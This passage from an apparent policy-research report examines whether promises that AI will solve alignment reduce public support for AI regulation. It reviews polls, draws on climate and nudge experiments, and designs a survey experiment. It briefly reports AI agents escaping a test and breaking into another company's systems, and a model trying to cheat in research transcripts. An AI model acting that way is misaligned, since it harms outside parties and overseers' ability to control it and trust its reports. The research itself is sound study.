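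People in both experiments were told about benefits, but not that engineers would bring the dangers of AI under control. The promise of control is a better reason to drop a rule than the promise of benefits.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports an experiment that did vary safety measures. Members of the public and AI researchers were asked to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. The project description mentioned safeguards, mentioned a lack of them, or did neither. But participants rated their support for the project, not for regulation, and someone can welcome a project because it has safeguards and still want a law to keep them in place.

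There also seems to be no AI version of the experiments in which voluntary programmes reduced demand for strict regulation. The nearest evidence comes from a seven-country conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which people preferred rules run by governments to rules run by private bodies, and safety to innovation. Because both kinds of rule were on offer, the result doesn't show whether people would ask for less from the government once companies had made their own commitments.

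### What Americans say they want

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

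Fewer people clearly favour slowing AI development when they can say they are unsure or decline to answer. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55 per cent said slowing it would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The rest weren't sure or didn't answer. Very few people want to stop AI development altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, links this to hopes for medical discoveries and a belief that the United States must keep ahead of China.

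Support for regulation is just as broad. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (21 October 2026), 66 per cent wanted more regulation, including majorities of both parties, and 12 per cent wanted less. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73 per cent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival.

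These figures probably overstate how much people would give up for safety. People give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI should stay under human control. Respondents in the seven-country study were asked how much they agreed that "AI requires regulation", and Mahajan and colleagues showed with geoengineering that people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. People may also like regulation in general more than any particular rule, as they do with climate policy.

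The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, tried to address this problem in *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026). The survey made people choose between options, paired each option with what the institute considered the strongest objection to it, and asked several questions in different ways. Support for oversight held up, which is some reassurance that the majority isn't just a product of wording. But the institute wrote the objections itself, and an opponent of regulation might have found stronger ones.

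### Who would believe the promise?

The public has little trust in the companies that promise automated alignment. In the Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults, conducted between 24 and 27 September, 74 per cent distrusted the leaders of AI companies, according to the Korean report by 최 (Choi), *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. The interviews ended two days before President Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would regulate themselves, so the results don't reflect reactions to it, even though Quinnipiac published them the day after the announcement.

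Many people distrust AI companies' motives even when the companies propose regulation. In Verasight's June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43 per cent thought the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Fifteen per cent saw both motives equally, and a third had no opinion. Asked who should have the final say in a dispute over safety, 49 per cent chose the government and 16 per cent the companies.

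Survey results differ on whether people who distrust companies are more likely to support regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports a 2023 national survey in which Americans who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing development or banning advanced AI. In the seven-country study, trust in technology firms was not significantly linked to support for regulation. The results may differ because the questions did. Someone who trusts AI companies can easily agree that AI needs some regulation, since the companies say so too, but a ban would stop them from doing what she trusts them to do.

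Neither result shows that trust lowers support for regulation. Someone who dislikes regulation of any kind may say she trusts companies because the alternative is to regulate them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change people's trust, for instance by giving a developer's safety assurance to a randomly chosen half of participants.

Polls give only hints of what people would think of AI systems that check other AI systems. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked who should read a medical scan if the AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3 per cent would rely on the AI alone, and 81 per cent wanted AI and a human together. Reading scans is very different from alignment research, but the answers suggest that better test results alone wouldn't persuade most people to give up human checks.

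Pollsters don't seem to have asked whether people know what alignment means, or whether they expect AI to solve it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found early in 2026 that 78 per cent of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but they could have done so without ever hearing about safety research.

The closest survey question comes from the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that most of 2,000 adults don't support building human-level AI until developers can prove it safe and controllable. Because their opposition is conditional, some of them might drop it if they came to believe that alignment was solved, but the report has no data on what they would accept as proof.

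### A promise that arrived with bad news

People who followed AI news in the summer of 2026 heard about both alignment failures and plans to fix them. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

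In September, promises and warnings about AI came within days of each other. Engadget noted that OpenAI announced it had built an "automated research intern" one day after acknowledging another incident of misalignment (*OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, at about the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules. An Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger to humanity. After security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had shown no sign of misalignment this severe.

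A reader who learns that an AI company has paused training may decide that the technology is dangerous, or that the company is careful and can be left alone. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but the published figures don't show whether these people wanted more regulation than other respondents did.

Three pollsters asked the same question before and after at least some of these events.

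| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI has a negative effect on society (The Straits Times) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

Opinion changed less than the headlines might suggest. The rise in support for regulation is probably more than chance if each poll questioned about a thousand people, but the two polls were ten months apart. The other two changes are small enough to be chance, and they point in opposite directions. The August poll came after the break-in at Hugging Face, so the last row can only reflect what happened in September.

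Much of the pessimism predates the incidents. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the 55 per cent in March was already a marked increase on the previous April. In January, six in ten of the 1,005 registered voters in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) said the use of AI was moving too fast. That is close to the 64 per cent who said in September that its development was moving too fast, though the two polls sampled different groups and used different wording.

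A better comparison may soon be possible. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 1,300 adults the same questions in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down part of its training system over the break-in. A third round would show how opinion has changed since then, but it couldn't separate the effect of the break-in from the effects of the resignation, the calls for a slowdown or the promise of automated alignment, because people heard about all of them within a few months.

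## What do the findings predict for promises that AI will align AI?

A careful account of automated alignment that includes the doubts about it probably won't change average support for regulating AI much. A flat promise that AI will solve the problem is more likely to lower support, especially if politicians offer it as a reason not to regulate. But nobody seems to have tested this on AI, which differs from climate change in ways that could make people react more weakly or more strongly.

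### What each kind of promise should do

Suppose a newspaper reports that AI systems have begun to do alignment research, that early results look good, and that nobody knows whether the methods will work on more capable systems. Average support for regulation among people who read this article should differ by less than 0.1 standard deviations from support among people who read only about the risks. On a typical five-point scale, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations is equivalent to about 13 in every hundred people moving one step. Confidence in this prediction is about 80 per cent, though this and the other percentages in this section are rough judgements.

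This prediction rests mainly on experiments by Antoan and colleagues and by Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, in which balanced accounts of solar geoengineering hardly changed support for climate policy. Good news about AI's benefits also changed people's beliefs much more than it changed their support for rules. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the geoengineering result applies to AI.

An article that says, without caveats, that AI will solve alignment within a few years should lower support more than the hedged article does (about 65 per cent confidence). Americans who read that geoengineering was a major solution worried less about the climate, but their support fell only indirectly. Any fall would probably be modest. Telling Swedes that a proven vaccine was weeks away made them 0.19 standard deviations less careful, and a promise about future research gives people much less to rely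 on.

Some readers will find automated alignment frightening, particularly if they learn that AI systems may have to supervise other AI systems because humans can't check the work. They might then support regulation more. An article about automated alignment has perhaps a 40 per cent chance of noticeably raising average support. The increases in support among people in Germany and the United States who read about geoengineering were statistically fragile. In Antoan and colleagues' study, readers became more worried about unproven technologies but did not support climate policy noticeably more. For support to rise, readers would also have to believe that regulation could make this kind of supervision unnecessary, for instance by giving human researchers more time.

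The last prediction, which deserves about 75 per cent confidence, is that a promise lowers support for regulation more when people can choose it instead of regulation than when it comes alongside regulation. In the American experiments on nudges, just reading about a green energy default didn't lower support for a carbon tax, but being able to choose the default did. The pattern extended to pensions. Support for expanding Social Security, the American state pension, was 59 per cent among people who decided on it first and 41 per cent among people who had first decided on a pension nudge.

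Voluntary action by companies can work in the same way. Stanford GSB reports that in simulations Malhotra and his co-authors based on their experiments, supporters of strict environmental regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of cases when companies did nothing. That fell to 16 per cent when every company took weak measures, such as using 30 per cent recycled plastic, and to 4 per cent when every company took stronger ones. Measures that covered only half the industry made little difference.

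If AI is similar, a weak safety agreement that every major developer signs could reduce demand for a law more than a strict agreement that only half of them sign. However, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) describes research on whether corporate efforts affect support for regulation as small but growing. The companies in these simulations were also already acting, whereas automated alignment is mostly still a plan.

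### Where the comparison with the climate may fail

There is a reason to expect promises of automated alignment to crowd out less support for precaution than promises of carbon removal. Automated alignment would rely on the same technology that people are worried about, whereas the machines that would remove carbon from the air are not what is warming the planet. Someone who fears that AI systems will deceive their developers has an obvious reason to doubt AI systems that report progress on alignment. Anthropic's finding that Claude tried to cheat in a small share of its research transcripts would strengthen that doubt.

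But the promise could also turn people against regulation, because the risk and the fix come from the same technology. If better AI is what makes AI safe, a law that slows AI development also delays the fix. A carbon tax doesn't delay carbon removal, and may help pay for it. A voter who believes the promise could therefore oppose a slowdown even if she feels just as threatened by AI, because she thinks the quickest way to safety is to keep building. She would have less reason to oppose independent testing, which needn't slow alignment research.

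The promise also comes from companies that the law would regulate, and most Americans distrust those companies' leaders. The companies' record gives people some reason for doubt. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments that the White House had drawn up with the industry in 2023, and only five got credit for reporting safety evaluations. Publicity about broken promises can also affect opinion. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, a survey experiment with 2,112 Swiss voters, accusing companies of greenwashing made people think self-regulation was less effective.

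However, distrust may not fully protect support for regulation. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes run by the regulated companies still reduced demand for strict rules. People may distrust a company's motives and still think its safety programme makes a law less urgent.

AI also brings benefits that people want, such as new medicines. Someone who supports regulation reluctantly, because she fears losing those benefits, has a motive to believe that the dangers will soon be under control. People have a similar motive to believe in a technological fix for climate change, because it would spare them from limiting things that fossil fuels provide, such as cheap flights and warm homes.

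Attitudes to AI are probably easier to change than attitudes to the climate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI rose from 50 to 70 per cent among the audience at a Harvard event. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. By contrast, Antoan and colleagues' texts, which were much shorter, barely changed how worried people were about global warming. The Harvard study had no comparison group, however, and the audience may have been repeating what they had just heard from the speaker.

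Opinion on AI may also be less tied to party loyalty than opinion on climate policy, and so easier to change. In the seven-country study *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, political ideology had no clear link with support for regulating AI, whereas it strongly divides Americans on climate policy. Less settled attitudes would make every effect larger, including any rise in support after an alarming article. But American opinion on AI changed only slightly between the polls before and after the incidents of summer 2026, so it can't be that easy to change.

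The cost of regulation also falls on different people. A carbon tax raises voters' own bills, but a law on AI testing costs developers first, and many voters would notice it only if it delayed a product. Voters therefore have less to gain from an excuse to drop the law. The nudge experiments gave mixed results on whether people turn to alternatives more readily when a precaution is painful, which weakens this argument. It is also weaker for people whose jobs or investments depend on AI.

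None of this gives a strong reason to expect a larger or smaller average effect than in the climate experiments. But it suggests that people who like AI products and trust the companies that make them have the most reason to relax, while people who distrust both may dismiss the promise or find it alarming. Reactions could vary more around the average than they did with geoengineering.

### From one article to years of publicity

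Most of the experiments measured opinions minutes after people read a single text. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) reports 18 experiments, mostly with people who do small paid tasks online, in which participants gave their opinions again about ten days later. On average, 44 per cent of the original effect remained. The effect lasted best for messages that gave people new information (58 per cent remained) and worst for messages that mostly reminded people of something they already knew or felt (18 per cent).

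Automated alignment is probably new to most people. If news of it lowered support for precaution by 0.10 standard deviations at first, support would still be about 0.06 lower after ten days. The effect might then stop shrinking. In one of the experiments, which used newspaper opinion pieces, 52 per cent of the effect remained after ten days and 50 per cent after thirty.

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) estimated in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* that the opinion pieces initially shifted readers' views by the equivalent of 10 to 20 percentage points. But those pieces argued directly for a policy and hardly changed opinions on other issues, so a report on alignment research that never mentions regulation may have little effect on support for it.

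People also hear replies to these promises. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a review of studies that followed people over time, found that most of the studies reported effects lasting beyond the first exposure, but that how long they lasted depended heavily on whether people also saw competing messages. A survey experiment that presents only the promise would overstate its effect in a month like September 2026, when calls for a slowdown were also in the news. It could understate the effect in a country where companies advertise the promise heavily and few people dispute it.

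Many people never see the news. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared a survey experiment with a real announcement about Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. In March 2007, the researchers told 346 people that Medicare would run out of money before Social Security did. Of these, 40 per cent said Medicare was in crisis, compared with 29 per cent of 163 people who weren't told. In April, the programme's trustees publicly announced much the same thing, but when the researchers questioned the 163 people again, the share who saw a crisis was still 29 per cent.

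This looks like a failure of the survey experiment, but only 53 of the 163 people relied mainly on a news source that had reported the key facts. If the announcement had affected those people as much as the survey text did, and nobody else, the average rise would have been:

(53 ÷ 163) × 11 = 3.6 percentage points

A sample of 163 people is too small to reliably detect such a small rise. Among the 53, the share who saw a crisis rose from 28 to 34 per cent, while it fell slightly among the others. That difference could be due to chance. In a second survey, with larger groups, the people most likely to have seen the news learned the facts and, if anything, became slightly more confident in Medicare. So there is some evidence that news reports change opinions less than survey texts do, even among people who see them, but this evidence is weaker than the unchanged 29 per cent suggests.

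Repetition could make the effect larger than any single experiment would suggest. If each story about automated alignment lowered support by 0.04 standard deviations, half of that lasted, and the effects added up, ten stories would leave support 0.2 standard deviations lower, although most experiments would miss the effect of one. In practice, the tenth story probably adds much less than the first, and alarming stories would raise support. To measure the combined effect, researchers would have to send people real news stories every week for several months and send a comparison group stories on another topic.

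### An experiment on promises about AI

A single experiment could test all four predictions, at least for short texts. Researchers would randomly assign people to six groups:

- The plain control reads about an unrelated subject, such as road repairs.
- The salience control reads about the risk that advanced AI systems won't behave as their developers intend, then a neutral passage that makes the text as long as the others.
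- The hedged group reads about the same risk, then that AI systems may help scientists to reduce it, with the main reasons for doubt.
- The unqualified group reads about the same risk, then that scientists expect AI systems to solve the problem within a few years.
- The developer group reads the unqualified promise word for word, except that a named AI company makes it.
- The alarm group reads about the same risk, then that AI systems will have to supervise other AI systems because people can't check the work themselves.

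*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), summarising earlier research, notes that support for regulation tends to rise when people learn about specific risks. Without the salience control, that rise could hide a fall in support caused by the promise.

The main question should ask about a specific law that has a drawback, such as a bill that bans releasing the most powerful models until independent testers approve them, even if this delays new products by a year. A separate question should ask about slowing AI development, because people who believe the promise may turn against a slowdown but still want testing. The 2023 survey in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* already has questions on slowing AI and banning some advanced systems. Each question should be worded in favour of the policy for half the participants and against it for the other half, since people tend to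 agree with whatever they read.

After the policy questions, researchers would ask how threatened people feel, how likely they think the fix is to work, and whether the text seemed to pressure them. They should measure political views, trust in AI companies and support for regulation in a separate survey a week earlier, so people are less likely to guess the study's purpose.

To measure behaviour, researchers could give each participant a small bonus and let them donate any of it to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. They could also offer to send each participant's representative a short message for or against the bill. Unlike the donation, the message would let opponents of the bill act on their view.

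Everyone would answer the policy questions again ten and thirty days later. At the end, researchers would tell all participants about a public fund for automated alignment research and ask them to decide on the testing bill. Half would learn that the fund will go ahead whatever they decide. The other half could choose the bill, the fund, both or neither. If support for the bill is lower among those who can choose the fund, the difference comes from having that choice, not from hearing about the fund. This task has to come last because it tells the control groups about automated alignment. At that point, researchers should also tell participants that the unqualified promise left out serious doubts.

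### How many people would it need?

The number depends on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual approximation is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent level in both directions, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The top of the fraction is about 15.7, which gives:

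- for 0.1 standard deviations: 15.7 ÷ 0.01 = 1,570 people per group
- for 0.05 standard deviations: 15.7 ÷ 0.0025 = 6,280 people per group

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. A study with six groups would need 9,420 people to detect a fall of 0.1 standard deviations and 37,680 to detect a fall of 0.05. The larger study would be expensive for a single survey question, but the smaller fall could still decide a close vote.

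If researchers also ask participants about their support a week earlier, and the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers reduces the number needed per group from 1,570 to about 800 (1,570 × (1 − 0.7²)). Testing several comparisons requires a stricter significance threshold, which increases the number needed. At the 1 per cent level, and without the earlier answers, researchers would need about 2,340 per group. They can avoid some of this increase by naming one main comparison in advance, ideally the unqualified promise against the salience control.

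With 1,570 people per group, the study would be less able to detect lasting effects and changes in behaviour. If a fall of 0.10 standard deviations shrank to 0.058 after ten days, the follow-up would have only about a 37 per cent chance of detecting it, even if everyone came back. If 15 per cent of the salience control group donated, roughly the share who gave to the climate fund in Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's study, researchers could reliably detect only a fall to below about 11.5 per cent.

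### Results that would count against the predictions

The first three rows of the table compare people's answers right after reading, and the last row covers the final choice about the bill and the fund.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A hedged promise changes average support by less than 0.1 standard deviations, compared with the salience control | 80% | A change clearly larger than that, in either direction |
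| An unqualified promise lowers support more than a hedged one | 65% | Support at least as high after the unqualified promise as after the hedged one |
| An alarming account raises support, compared with the salience control | 40% | Readers become more worried about AI, but their support stays level or falls |
| A promise does more harm when people can choose it instead of regulation | 75% | Equal support for the bill whether or not people can choose the fund in its place |

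To confirm the prediction about hedged promises, researchers would need an equivalence test. If the true effect were zero, they would have about a 75 per cent chance of ruling out a change of 0.1 standard deviations with 1,570 people in each group. Even if they measured the same average support after both promises, the unqualified promise could still lower support by up to 0.07 standard deviations more than the hedged one.

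The table has no row for the developer group because the evidence doesn't strongly favour either answer. If support falls as much when a company makes the promise as when unnamed scientists do, the public's distrust protects support for regulation less than the polls might suggest. If support rises instead and people say they felt pressured, that would be the first good evidence of reactance to a promised fix.
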